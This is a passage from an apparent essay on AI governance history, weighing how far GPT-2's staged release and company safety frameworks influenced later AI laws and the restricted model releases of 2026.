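It is harder to establish how much of this comes from GPT-2, though some influence is documented. The GPT-3 paper explicitly reused the 2019 scheme for classifying threat actors. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI acknowledges that it drew on Meta's criteria and that its safeguard reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic believes that company frameworks helped shape SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code. It has an interest in that conclusion, but GovAI also describes the frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

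The similarity between GPT-2's staged release and the restricted releases of 2026 is weaker evidence of influence. Software companies had long tested products on small groups first, and security researchers already warned defenders about flaws before telling the public. The methods also differed, since OpenAI released progressively larger models to everyone, while Anthropic gave one powerful model to a few organizations. Amodei and Jack Clark worked at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release and later helped found Anthropic. They knew the earlier release well, so it plausibly influenced Anthropic's approach, but this does not prove that it shaped any particular decision in 2026.
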